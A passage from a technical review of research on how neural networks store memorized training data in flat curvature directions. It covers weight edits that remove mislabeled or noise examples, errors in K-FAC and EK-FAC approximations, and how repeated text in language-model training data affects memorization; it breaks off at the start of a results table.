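The simplest version of the argument, in which each noise image has its own direction, also fails in the first layer, because 432 weights allow at most 432 directions at right angles to one another and there are 500 noise images. If the noise images all share a direction that no photograph uses, averaging divides its curvature by about 100, compared with about 50,000 for a direction that only one image uses. That could still be enough to put the shared direction near the bottom of the ranking.

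In the last layer, by contrast, accuracy on the training photographs, test photographs and noise images rose together as k increased, and the top 5% or so of the directions held nearly everything the network needed to classify all three. By this stage, the network probably represents a noise image labeled "ship" much like a photograph of a ship, so the same output weights classify both and no direction matters only for the noise images.

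Memorization may still affect the last layer temporarily, as with the rise in effective rank that Bathula and Joshi observed there. Difficult images did not cause that rise. At the peak, removing a typical mislabeled image lowered the effective rank by about 0.07, while removing a typical correctly labeled image with a high loss lowered it by only 0.00006. Even then, the gradients of mislabeled images overlapped heavily. With 60% wrong labels, gradients from thousands of images had an effective rank of only about 97.

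### Leaving the wrong labels out of the Fisher matrix

For the network trained with some wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues computed each layer's Fisher matrix twice, once from correctly labeled images only and once from a sample of the full training set. In the first layer, the choice made little difference. With either matrix, the steepest directions supported the correct labels better than the wrong ones. After the edit, the network still gave some of the wrong labels, but it gave the true labels of mislabeled images at a rate well above chance.

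Deeper in the network, the choice of matrix mattered. In the second-to-last convolutional layer, the matrix from correctly labeled images separated the true labels from the wrong ones. As k increased, training and test accuracy peaked before the wrong labels had fully returned. With the matrix from the full training set, the curves lay closer together. Editing all the layers at once, with a separate matrix for each, made the contrast stronger. The steepest directions then favored the true labels if the matrices came from correctly labeled images, but the separation broke down if they came from the full training set.

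If averaging alone made memory directions flat, leaving the mislabeled images out of the Fisher matrix should make little difference. Suppose each mislabeled image has a curvature of 25 along its own private direction, and every image has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. In a sample of 5,000 images, including a mislabeled image raises the average curvature along its private direction from 0 to 0.005. The curvature along the shared direction is still 200 times larger, so an edit that keeps the directions with the most curvature would give almost the same result whether or not the matrix included the mislabeled images.

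The mislabeled images, as a group, must therefore add a lot of curvature to directions near the top of the ranking. They could share directions with one another. If a tenth of the images have curvature in a direction, averaging over all the images divides that curvature by only ten. Each mislabeled image could also have more curvature than a correctly labeled one in directions where all images have some.

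A difference in confidence could produce this second effect. Suppose the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.999 on correctly labeled images and 0.98 on mislabeled ones. The factor p(1 − p) is then about 0.001 for the correctly labeled images and 0.02 for the mislabeled ones. If all the images are otherwise equally sensitive to a direction, the mislabeled images, which make up a tenth of the training set, contribute more than two-thirds of the curvature in that direction. A matrix computed from the full training set would then rank directions mostly by their importance to the wrong labels.

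Confident predictions are a particular concern in a network that has fitted all its training labels. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) note in *Model-centric Data Manifold* that the Fisher matrix is informative only well before training ends. As the predictions become more confident, more images contribute almost nothing to the matrix, and the ranking increasingly depends on the rest, which may be mostly mislabeled.

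Gradients during training suggest that mislabeled images can have a large combined effect even when there are few of them. In the ResNet-9 experiments of *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, the mislabeled images contributed only slightly less total gradient norm than all the others, even when only 1% of the labels were wrong. The average gradient norm of a mislabeled image must therefore have been nearly a hundred times that of a correctly labeled one. But these gradients were computed with the recorded labels and over the whole of training, so they do not establish how much curvature mislabeled images have at the end.

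The clean-data result gives the better separation, but it is weak evidence for averaging. If the sample contains no mislabeled images, a direction that only those images use has zero curvature, whether or not averaging would have flattened it. The result does show that correct and wrong labels depend on partly different directions. This would help with editing only if the editor already knew which labels were right.

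Merullo and colleagues' edit to the vision transformer worked with a sample from the full training set, so it did not need clean data. That network was much larger, had not fitted all its wrong labels, and had its curvature estimated with K-FAC. Any of these differences could explain the better separation, so it would be useful to recompute the vision transformer's matrices without mislabeled images.

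### Which images make a direction steep

Bernstein and colleagues next measured how much each image contributes to the curvature of a direction. For eigenvector uₖ, the contribution of image i is

cᵢ = uₖᵀFᵢuₖ,

where Fᵢ is the Fisher matrix for that image alone. The participation ratio, which runs from 1/n for a single contributing image to 1 for equal contributions, is

Ψ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)² / [n(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)].

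If 100 of 1,000 images contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, for example, the ratio is 0.1.

A low participation ratio does not prove that most of a direction's curvature comes from a few images, because squaring gives large contributions extra weight. In the earlier example, one image contributes 25 and each of the 999 others contributes 0.1. The participation ratio is only about 0.025, but the 999 others supply four-fifths of the curvature.

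To compare groups, they restricted the sum in the numerator to one group and left the denominator unchanged. Dividing one group's restricted ratio by another's cancels the denominator and leaves the square of the ratio of their total contributions. For example, if 10% of the images are mislabeled and every image contributes equally, the restricted ratios are 0.81 for the correctly labeled images and 0.01 for the mislabeled ones. The first is 81 times the second, so the correctly labeled images have √81 = 9 times the total curvature of the mislabeled ones.

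In the first layer of the network with noise images, the overall participation ratio fell about tenfold from the steepest directions to the flattest. The photographs dominated the steepest directions, and the noise images contributed mainly to the flattest. The averaging argument predicts this pattern for a group of images that share unusual directions. But the ratio would have fallen much further if the directions were private to single images. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.05, for instance, the flattest directions would still depend on the equivalent of 5% of the images.

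In the first layer, mislabeled images supplied the same share of the curvature in the flattest directions as in the steepest. This is the constant ratio mentioned earlier as evidence against simple dilution.

Mislabeled images can supply a constant share of the curvature and still be sharper than correctly labeled ones. If each one had three times the curvature of a correctly labeled image in every direction, the mislabeled tenth would supply 25% of the total in every direction. Averaging would then not move the curvature of memorized images to the bottom of the ranking, because they would share their high-curvature directions with the other images.

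Yet the edit of this same layer did favour true labels over wrong ones, possibly because wrong labels are easier to disturb. A mislabeled photograph of a cat still has the features of a cat, which favour the true label, so the network needs some extra adjustment to overcome them. An edit that disturbed all images equally could undo this adjustment before it changed many correct answers. The network would then recover true labels even though mislabeled images did not depend on flat directions more than others did.

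### Removing the directions of a single image

Bernstein and colleagues also made the opposite edit, computing the Fisher matrix of one image and removing its top eigenvectors from the weights. In a ten-class network, one image has at most nine curved directions, so removing nine eigenvectors removes every direction in which a small change to the weights would affect that image's predicted probabilities.

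This test avoids part of the problem with saturation, because scaling down an image's whole Fisher matrix does not change its eigenvectors. An image therefore still has a set of directions to remove when the network is almost certain of its label. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network still predicted the recorded label.

| Source of the removed directions | Images tested | None removed | 1 | 4 | 9 |
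|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A noise image | All noise images | 100.0 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 75.6 |
| A noise image | Training photographs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A photograph, in the network with noise images | Training photographs of the same class | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| A mislabeled image | Mislabeled images | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| A correctly labeled image, in the network with wrong labels | Mislabeled images | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
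| A correctly labeled image, in the network with wrong labels | Training images of the same class | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.1 |

Removing the nine directions of one noise image makes the network misclassify about 122 of the 500 noise images. Only about 50 noise images share that image's label, so the damage must extend to other labels. The training photographs are almost unaffected. The noise images therefore depend on shared directions, which contradicts the assumption that each has its own. Photographs hardly use these directions, so averaging still makes the directions flat.

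The mislabeled images barely affect one another. Removing nine directions of one mislabeled image makes the network lose only 0.2% of the wrong labels, the same as removing nine directions of a correctly labeled image. There is no sign of a direction that wrong labels in general depend on, so the assumption of nearly separate directions fits mislabeled images better than noise images.

However, accuracy is an insensitive measure of overlap, because a network that has fitted every label can become much less certain of an image without changing its answer. Photographs of the same class surely share features, yet removing nine directions of one photograph changes the answer for only about 1% of the others. Measuring the rise in loss would detect overlaps that leave the answers unchanged.

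The separate directions of mislabeled images also seem hard to reconcile with their constant share of the curvature, but that share was measured only in the first layer. That layer has only 432 weights, too few to give each of the 5,000 mislabeled images a separate direction. Any such directions would have to be in the larger, later layers, so the obvious next step is to measure participation ratios there.

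After their own directions were removed, correctly labeled photographs kept their labels more often than noise images kept their memorized ones, and the gap widened as more directions were removed. Mislabeled images switched to their true label more often than they kept the wrong one. This supports the idea that shared features still favour the true label after the memory is gone.

Removing more directions did not steadily improve recovery of the true label. When a network is nearly certain, an image's steepest direction mostly reflects the contrast between the recorded label and the next most likely one. For a mislabeled image, the next most likely label may well be the true one, so removing the first direction would help the network predict it. Removing more directions would also disturb the contrasts with other classes and could make the network predict one of those classes instead.

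### A direction that many wrong labels share

Another kind of edit suggests that networks do respond to wrong labels in a partly shared way. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) took networks that had memorized wrong labels and briefly trained them further on new images, all mislabeled. They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original network. The change could not contain memories of particular training images, because the new images had not been in the training set.

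For a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, this edit raised test accuracy from 77.9% to 81.2%. The same network trained only on the correctly labeled images reached 88.9%, so the edit recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Subtracting a random change of the same size in each layer lowered accuracy to 66.0%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the change. On average, the edit recovered 69% of the lost accuracy in networks based on CLIP, which was pretrained on a large collection of images, and 35% in networks trained from random weights.

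These results are compatible with mislabeled images being nearly independent in the ResNet-20. Training on many wrong labels may both store the labels and blur the boundaries between classes, and one weight change could partly undo the blurring while most of the stored labels remain. In support of this, Mozafari and colleagues found that the classes formed more distinct clusters after the edit. If this explanation is right, test accuracy improved because the edit repaired some of the damage that wrong labels have in common, and the nine steepest directions of a single image need not include much of that damage.

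### Memorized rules in a transformer

Bernstein and colleagues trained transformers on hidden rules of the form y = w·x, and these transformers memorized rules instead of images. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y) that follow one rule, where x is a list of five numbers. The training sequences all use rules from a fixed set of M rules.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares two ideal ways to solve a noisy version of this task. One is ridge regression, which estimates w from the pairs in the prompt using least squares with a penalty on large values. It also works for rules that weren't in training. The other is to memorize the M training rules and average them, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²). Here E is the rule's total squared error on the pairs in the prompt, and σ² is the noise variance.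 The experiments use σ² = 0.125, so a rule with E = 1 gets 1.8% of the weight of a rule that fits exactly.

Their transformers ended up close to the memorizing solution with 128 or fewer training rules and close to ridge regression with 362 or more. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues also estimated the average rise in loss at nearby weights. With few rules, this rise was smaller for transformers that had memorized them than for those that had learned ridge regression, and it became larger only as the number of rules grew. A memorizing solution can therefore be flatter if there is little to memorize.

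Bernstein and colleagues improved predictions for new rules only when they edited the MLP of the second block. As described earlier, that edit closed about half the gap to the model's best performance during training. Editing any of the other components they tested, including the MLPs of the first and third blocks, worsened predictions for both new and memorized rules. Low curvature alone therefore did not identify memorized rules, since the flat directions in most of the transformer also supported the general method.

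Saturation is an unlikely explanation for this result, because it does not occur with squared error, the usual loss for this task.

Averaging also has a smaller effect here than in the image networks, because every training sequence follows a memorized rule, so there are no other examples to outnumber the memorized ones. Averaging over the training set can only reduce the curvature along a direction that serves one rule relative to directions that serve all the rules, by a factor of about M rather than by the number of sequences.

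The machinery for using the memorized rules may be shared. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced a similar process in two-layer transformers that learned to predict sequences of states. Each sequence followed one of a fixed set of tables giving the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. To use a memorized table, the transformer built a summary of the sequence, used it to identify the table, and retrieved the probabilities. This required both attention layers and both MLPs.

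If the regression transformers work the same way, editing the second MLP could interrupt retrieval of all the rules without deleting them individually. Computing participation ratios by rule instead of by sequence would show whether each flat direction in that MLP is used for one rule or many.

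## What the Kronecker approximation does to rare directions

Merullo and colleagues ranked directions with K-FAC, while Bernstein and colleagues computed each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. K-FAC is least reliable for directions that very few examples use, which is where memorized examples should be stored. Some of the flatness in the larger models could therefore be approximation error.

### Averaging activations and gradients separately

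Along a direction uvᵀ, K-FAC replaces the average of (u·g)²(v·a)² with the product of two separate averages, so its error is the covariance of the two factors. It underestimates the curvature if the examples with large activations along v also have large gradients along u. A private direction is an extreme case, because the large activation and the large gradient come from the same single example.

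Suppose that 99% of the examples use activation direction 1 with gradient direction 1. The other 1%, a share ε = 0.01, use activation direction 2 with gradient direction 2. If all these vectors have length 1, the activation matrix and the gradient matrix both have eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.01, and K-FAC multiplies them in every combination:

| Activation direction | Gradient direction | Examples that use the pair | Exact curvature | K-FAC estimate |
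|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1 − ε = 0.99 | (1 − ε)² = 0.9801 |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | ε = 0.01 | ε² = 0.0001 |
| 1 | 2 | None | 0 | ε(1 − ε) = 0.0099 |
| 2 | 1 | None | 0 | ε(1 − ε) = 0.0099 |

K-FAC makes the rare pair look 100 times flatter than it is and assigns curvature to two pairs that no example uses, so the rare pair drops from second place to last. An edit that keeps 99.5% of the exact curvature would keep the rare pair. An edit that keeps 99.5% of the K-FAC curvature would keep the common pair and the two unused ones, but delete the rare pair and the memory it stores.

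At the 60% and 75% thresholds that Merullo and colleagues chose, both versions would keep only the common pair. Averaging alone makes the rare pair 99 times flatter than the common one. K-FAC raises that ratio to 9,801 without changing their order, so in this example it exaggerates a real difference.

Martens and Grosse show that the approximation error disappears if activations and gradients are jointly normal. Along private directions they are very far from jointly normal, since both are zero for almost every example and large for one.

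### When K-FAC changes the order

K-FAC can also make a steep direction look flat. Suppose the squared gradients of the rare examples are s times as large as those of the common ones. The exact curvature is then εs for the rare pair and 1 − ε for the common pair, while K-FAC estimates ε²s and (1 − ε)². If the rare examples make up 10% of the data (ε = 0.1), the rare pair is steeper than the common pair once s exceeds 9, but K-FAC ranks it lower until s exceeds 81.

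The vision transformer with 10% wrong labels could fall in this range. In the earlier example of unequal confidence, the factor p(1 − p) was about 20 times as large for the mislabeled images. With s = 20, the exact curvatures are 2.0 for the mislabeled images' pair and 0.9 for the common pair. K-FAC estimates 0.2 and 0.81. An edit that keeps 75% of the curvature would keep both pairs using the exact values, but would delete the mislabeled images' pair using K-FAC's estimates.

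Merullo and colleagues successfully removed memorized wrong labels using a sample from the full training set, but Bernstein and colleagues found that the exact matrix from such a sample separated wrong labels from correct ones poorly in a later layer. The results may differ because K-FAC underestimated how steep the memories were, which helped the edit. This explanation is untested, and it requires mislabeled images to share activation and gradient directions that correctly labeled images rarely use.

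The error can also go the other way. Suppose 49.5% of the examples pair activation 1 with gradient 1, another 49.5% pair activation 2 with gradient 2, and the remaining 1% pair activation 1 with gradient 2. The exact curvature of this rare combination is 0.01, but K-FAC estimates it as 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.255, slightly more than the 0.250 it gives each of the common pairs. An edit that keeps the directions with the highest estimated curvature would therefore keep the memory first.

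K-FAC makes rare combinations of common parts look steep, so it makes a memory look flat only if its activation and its gradient are both rare. A mislabeled photograph of a cat might be stored in such a combination if it activates a layer much as other cat photographs do and only its label is unusual. The K-FAC edit erased nearly all the wrong labels in the vision transformer, so few of them can have been stored entirely in combinations that K-FAC ranked among the steepest.

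### Correcting the eigenvalues

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) proposed a correction called EK-FAC in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*. It keeps K-FAC's directions but estimates the curvature of each one directly, as the average of (u·g)²(v·a)². In the example with a 1% group, EK-FAC gives the exact curvatures, 0.99 and 0.01 for the two pairs in use and zero for the others. It also restores the correct order in both examples where K-FAC changes it.

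George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's error is never larger than K-FAC's when measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences between matrix entries. Both methods leave out the same off-diagonal entries when the exact matrix is written in K-FAC's directions, but EK-FAC gets the diagonal right. They caution that a better approximation of the matrix need not give a better approximation of its inverse, which training methods use.

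EK-FAC can still fail if K-FAC's directions are wrong. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 examples share one pair of activation and gradient directions, and each of the other 1,000 is a memorized example with its own pair. Each memorized example then has an exact curvature of 1/10,000 = 0.0001. But in both the activation matrix and the gradient matrix, all 1,000 rare directions have the same eigenvalue, 0.0001, so any rotation of these directions gives an equally valid set of eigenvectors.

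With a typical rotation, each memory is spread over about a million pairs. EK-FAC gets the total curvature of these pairs right, at 0.1, but divides it among all of them, so each gets about 0.0000001. That is ten times K-FAC's estimate but still a thousand times too low for a direction that holds a memory. Eigenvalues in a real network are rarely identical, but directions with nearly equal eigenvalues mix easily. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) describes the general limitation, which is that EK-FAC's correction rescales K-FAC's directions but does not rotate them.

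*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) derives an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on its eigenvalues. The derivation assumes that the true matrix has the same eigenvectors as EK-FAC. In that case the corrected eigenvalues would be exact apart from sampling error, so the bound does not cover the mixing of rare directions.

### Other approximations

K-FAC also treats different layers as independent, which *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) lists as the other core approximation. Martens and Grosse found that this assumption fits the inverse of the Fisher matrix fairly well but not the matrix itself. The assumption is therefore easier to justify for training, which uses the inverse, than for ranking directions by curvature.

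Ignoring the connections between layers causes no error when an edit changes a single weight matrix. When an edit changes several matrices, their effects on the output add up before they are squared. Suppose steps in two layers each change an output by 5. Under squared error, each step has a curvature of 25, so treating the layers as independent gives a total of 50. But together the steps change the output by 10, so the true curvature is 100.

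Treating L matrices as independent can make the curvature estimate too low by a factor of at most L. The edit to the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model changed six matrices, so the estimate could miss at most five-sixths of the joint curvature. That error is small compared with the dilution of a direction that only one passage in millions of tokens uses. The estimate can also be too high by any factor, because changes in different layers can cancel each other.

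In language models, K-FAC also ignores connections between token positions. Merullo and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens and averaged the activations and gradients over all positions except the last. But attention carries information forward, so the prediction of one token can depend on a layer's output at many earlier positions, and a change in the layer's weights changes all of those outputs at once. If ten positions contribute equally to the change in a prediction, the exact curvature is proportional to 10² = 100, while adding up the positions separately gives only 10.

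This would make memorized passages look flatter relative to other text only if recited tokens depended on more positions than ordinary tokens do. That is plausible for a passage that the model recites only after a long prompt, but it needs measuring.

Counting tokens separately also changes the amount of dilution. If all 48 tokens of a recited continuation use the same private pair, and the sample of 20 million tokens includes them, averaging divides the pair's curvature by about 400,000 instead of 20 million. K-FAC would apply this factor to both the activation and the gradient, and so divide the curvature by it twice.

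Sampling labels can make memorized examples that the model predicts confidently look even flatter. For two classes and p = 0.99, the exact average of the squared gradient is proportional to p(1 − p) = 0.0099. A single sampled label gives (1 − p)² = 0.0001 in 99 cases out of 100 and p² = 0.98 in the other. These errors average out for a shared direction because thousands of examples contribute to it, but a private direction has only one relevant example, so its estimate is usually 99 times too low. Bernstein and colleagues did not sample labels, so they avoided this error.

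Merullo and colleagues warn that the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, but they consider their edit unaffected. This is reasonable because the edit deletes everything below a cutoff, regardless of order. Numerical error would matter more for a claim about which of the flattest directions hold memories. In single precision, a computed eigenvalue can be off by roughly a ten-millionth of the largest one, so the order of eigenvalues smaller than that is largely unreliable.

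### How accurate K-FAC is in tests

Most tests of K-FAC compare whole matrices, so they are poor at detecting errors in rare directions. In the example with a 1% group, the Frobenius error is only 2% of the exact matrix's norm, although the estimate for the rare pair is off by a factor of 100. Comparing sorted eigenvalues is even more misleading. The second-largest eigenvalue is 0.01 in the exact matrix and 0.0099 in K-FAC's approximation, but K-FAC's value belongs to a pair that no example uses.

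Martens and Grosse compared K-FAC with the exact Fisher matrix of a small network (20 units per hidden layer) that they had partly trained on shrunken MNIST digits. The absolute errors over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers added up to 2,894.4, against a theoretical upper limit of 4,134.6. These figures do not give the relative error. Martens and Grosse concluded from plots of the matrices that K-FAC captures the "coarse structure" of the Fisher matrix. Large entries dominate both the plots and the sum, so the comparison mainly tests steep directions.

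Even there, K-FAC can be far off. In *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks*, Koroko, Anciaux-Sedrakian and colleagues (2022) trained three autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. They computed the exact Fisher matrix of the fifth layer throughout training. For the MNIST autoencoder, K-FAC's relative error peaked at about 6.5 for both the matrix entries and the eigenvalues. An estimate of zero everywhere would have had an error of 1. They computed each matrix from a single batch, which was 512 images for MNIST, so the figure applies to small samples.

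They also tested four alternatives, all of which had lower errors than K-FAC. One finds the single Kronecker product closest to the exact matrix. In the example with a 1% group, this product would keep the common pair at 0.99 but lose the memory completely by setting the rare pair to zero, even though its Frobenius error would be half of K-FAC's. The most accurate alternative is a sum of two Kronecker products, which would reproduce the 1% example exactly. The example with 1,000 separate memories would need 1,001 products.

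George and colleagues compared eigenvalues in the fourth layer of another MNIST autoencoder. K-FAC's eigenvalues soon moved far from the exact ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer. The test favored EK-FAC because they fixed the directions at the start of training, then updated EK-FAC's eigenvalues but not K-FAC's. They also used recorded labels, and their distance measure again depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues.

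Influence functions are a more sensitive test of flat directions. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if one training example were left out. The calculation multiplies the example's gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix and then by the gradient of the prediction, and the inverse gives flat directions the most weight. Hong and colleagues calculated influence functions for small fully connected networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. More accurate curvature consistently gave better influence estimates, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also reports better influence estimates from EK-FAC than from K-FAC.

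How well such a test detects errors in small curvatures depends on damping, a constant added to every curvature to keep the inverse stable. With damping of 0.001, the inverse for the rare pair is 91 using the exact curvature of 0.01 and 909 using K-FAC's 0.0001. With damping of 0.1, the inverses are 9.1 and 10.0, so K-FAC's hundredfold error in the curvature has little effect. A good influence estimate is therefore weak evidence that K-FAC is accurate for curvatures well below the damping constant.

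*Under the Influence*, the November 2026 comparison of attribution methods, found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction in GPT-2-type language models. But it compressed the gradients before estimating curvature, which could mix rare directions with common ones. It also looked for training sentences that share a grammatical pattern or a fact with the test sentence, and many sentences may do so. The correction could still matter for a passage that appears in only one part of the training data.

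None of these tests measured whether memorized examples use the directions that K-FAC ranks lowest. The results on influence functions are the closest evidence, and they suggest that K-FAC's main weakness is its eigenvalues, at least in small networks.

### What the exact Fisher matrix rules out

The experiments by Bernstein and colleagues show that memory directions can be flat without any error from K-FAC. The noise images in the first layer of their ResNet-20 and the memorized rules in one MLP of their transformers both appeared in flat directions without the product of separate averages that K-FAC uses.

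For wrong labels, the exact matrix gives less support, because the clear separation in a later layer depended on leaving the mislabeled images out. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers may change in larger models. Their matrices also omit connections between layers. The exact results therefore leave open whether K-FAC's errors contributed to the success with the vision transformer and OLMo-2.

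Running K-FAC on the ResNet-20 would be an imperfect test. Koroko and colleagues note that K-FAC needs two extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* also found that EK-FAC did worse on convolutional networks than on fully connected ones. A small vision transformer trained with 10% wrong labels would be closer to the original experiment. An MLP matrix with 64 inputs and 256 outputs has 16,384 weights, so its exact Fisher matrix has about 268 million entries and takes up roughly a gigabyte.

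The comparison would rank directions by K-FAC, by EK-FAC and by the eigenvectors of the exact matrix, using the same images and all possible labels each time. Each edit would change the weights by the same total amount. If all three edits erased the wrong labels equally well, K-FAC would only have exaggerated how flat the memories are. If the edit based on the exact matrix kept the wrong labels and the K-FAC edit erased them, the K-FAC edit would work partly because of the approximation. As with the edits based on single images, the loss would be a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

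In a large model, a simpler check is possible without the exact matrix. Let D be the part of a weight matrix that the edit deletes. The exact curvature in the direction of the edit is proportional to the average of (gᵀDa)², with the terms for all positions in a sequence added before squaring. One could compute this average in OLMo-2 for ordinary text and for recited passages, using enough sampled labels to reduce the noise. A low value for ordinary text would confirm that the edit follows a flat direction of the model itself. A much higher value for recited passages would also support dilution as the reason.

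## Text repeated many times in the training data

Averaging curvature over a dataset flattens a private direction because only one example uses it. But much of the text that language models reproduce, such as software licences, Bible verses and website menus, occurs many times in the training data, and every copy adds to the average curvature. If a model memorizes text mainly because it is repeated, the directions that store it might not be flat.

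### How copies change the average

Suppose that k of the 1,000 examples in the hundred-memory model are copies of one memorized text. The average curvature along that text's private direction is then 25k/1,000, which is 0.025 for one copy and 0.25 for ten. At 40 copies it reaches 1, the same as the shared direction, so an edit that starts with the flattest directions would no longer delete this memory first.

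Forty copies are enough only because the dataset is so small. The copies have to make up 4% of the data, and no single passage does in a web-scale corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text with passages inserted up to 256 times. Insertions averaged about 98 tokens, so 256 copies took up about 25,000 of the 100 billion training tokens, or one four-millionth. For the two averages to be equal, the private direction's curvature on its own passage would have to be four million times the shared direction's.

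However, a memory only needs a curvature above the cut-off to survive an edit, and the cut-off can be far below the curvature of the steepest shared direction. If the cut-off is one ten-thousandth of that direction's curvature, a private direction with a curvature of 25 survives when the copies make up at least 0.0004% of the data. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, that is 4 million tokens, or about 83,000 copies of a 48-token passage. The real number could be much higher or lower, because Merullo and colleagues do not report the curvature at their cut-off.

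If a passage's activation and gradient are both private, K-FAC underestimates its curvature because it multiplies by the passage's share of the data twice. The estimate becomes 25(k/1,000)², which reaches 1 at 200 copies instead of 40. The sample may also miss the passage. A passage with 10,000 copies in a trillion tokens occurs once in every 100 million tokens on average, so a random sample of 20 million tokens, the size used for OLMo-2, would miss it about four times out of five.

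Saturation also limits how much copies raise the curvature, because a model that sees a passage more often usually predicts it more confidently. In the earlier case with weight decay, where a memorized example had its own weight, the slope of the loss from k copies balances the penalty when 1 − p is about 0.001z/k, where z is the output. Substituting this into the average curvature, (k/1,000) × 100 × p(1 − p), cancels k and leaves about 0.0001z, because p is close to 1. The output z grows only with the logarithm of k. A hundred copies therefore raise the curvature from 0.0005 to about 0.0009, whereas they would raise it to 0.05 if confidence stayed constant.

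Large language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so they may never reach this balance. If they don't, extra copies of a text could raise the curvature more. But repetition does not always move memories out of flat directions. In the regression transformers of Bernstein and colleagues, every memorized rule recurred throughout training, yet removing the flattest directions of one MLP still worsened predictions for those rules.

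### How much repetition recitation takes

Several studies have found that models recite text more often when it is repeated in the training data. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without duplicates. Also in 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of copies predicts how often a model regenerates a sequence. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that memorization rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) confirmed this.

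*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts how many copies the training data contains of each sequence that the Pythia models memorized. These models are open, and their training data is public. A sequence counts as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32. For the largest model, with 12 billion weights, about 84% of the 1.87 million memorized sequences had more than five copies. Another 3% followed simple patterns, such as rising numbers, that a model can continue without having memorized them. The remaining 13% had at most five copies and followed no such pattern. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, this last group made up only 4.5% of memorized sequences, so rare text is a larger share of what larger models memorize.

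The training data for these models had been deduplicated, but many shorter passages were still repeated. The printed examples range from a list of the tribes of Israel, with 7 copies, to a line of Java documentation, with 18,963. Even the highest of these counts is below the 83,000 copies in the calculation above, though the comparison is loose because the corpora differ in size.

Prashanth and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict which sequences the language model memorizes. More copies made memorization more likely among sequences with up to five copies, but the number of copies hardly mattered above five.

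In existing training data, it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself. A licence, for example, is both common and formulaic. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting chosen texts a set number of times. For *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on 103 billion tokens that included book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. Extraction rose with the number of copies, but each further copy added less. Even so, the model gave the true continuation a probability of at least 0.1% in only about 1% of the passages tested. Passages at the start of an excerpt were easier to extract.

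Wei and colleagues also varied the size of the corpus. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same insertions in both corpora. On nearly all tasks, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. They also call this dilution, but they mean weaker memorization rather than lower curvature. The two effects are related because both depend on a passage's share of the data. Models tend to recite the passages with the largest shares, and averaging reduces curvature least along those passages' directions.

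Models do not always memorize repeated text. The two *Apertus* (2025) models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, reproduced none of the book passages that appeared up to 128 times in their training data. The developers attribute this to a training loss that skips some tokens, which prevents the model from learning long unbroken sequences. But the models were trained on at least 12 trillion tokens, so 128 copies were also a much smaller share of the data than in the other experiments.

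Exact copies may also be the wrong thing to count. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text from prompts, cites a 2024 finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. If near-copies use the same weight directions, more examples share those directions than a count of exact copies implies. Much of the rare text that Pythia memorized is legal or religious, which suggests that variants of it are common. However, Prashanth and colleagues found that rare sequences with many close variants were no more likely to be memorized, and were sometimes less likely.

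### Frequent and rare memorized text in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues investigated why some text needs many copies to be memorized and other text does not. They used Prashanth and colleagues' terms, in which a memorized sequence is "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurs at most five times. "Recited" has a narrower meaning here than for the OLMo-2 passages, whose numbers of copies are unknown. Two control groups held unmemorized sequences, one with more than five copies of each and one with at most five. Each group had 32 sequences after a filter removed code and repetitive text.

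The method splits the effect of a training update on a sequence's loss into three factors:

- Sensitivity is the length of the sequence's loss gradient, averaged over the update. It measures how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the weights.
- Update magnitude is the distance that the update moves the weights.
- Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the update, with signs chosen so that a positive alignment lowers the loss.

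The released Pythia checkpoints allowed them to simulate an update at many points in training. They used 1,024 ordinary training sequences and added the sequences under study, so they could measure each sequence's alignment with its own update and with the update from the other data. For the model with 1 billion weights, the results for most of training were as follows:

| Group | Copies | Memorized | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with other data |
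|---|---|---|---|---|
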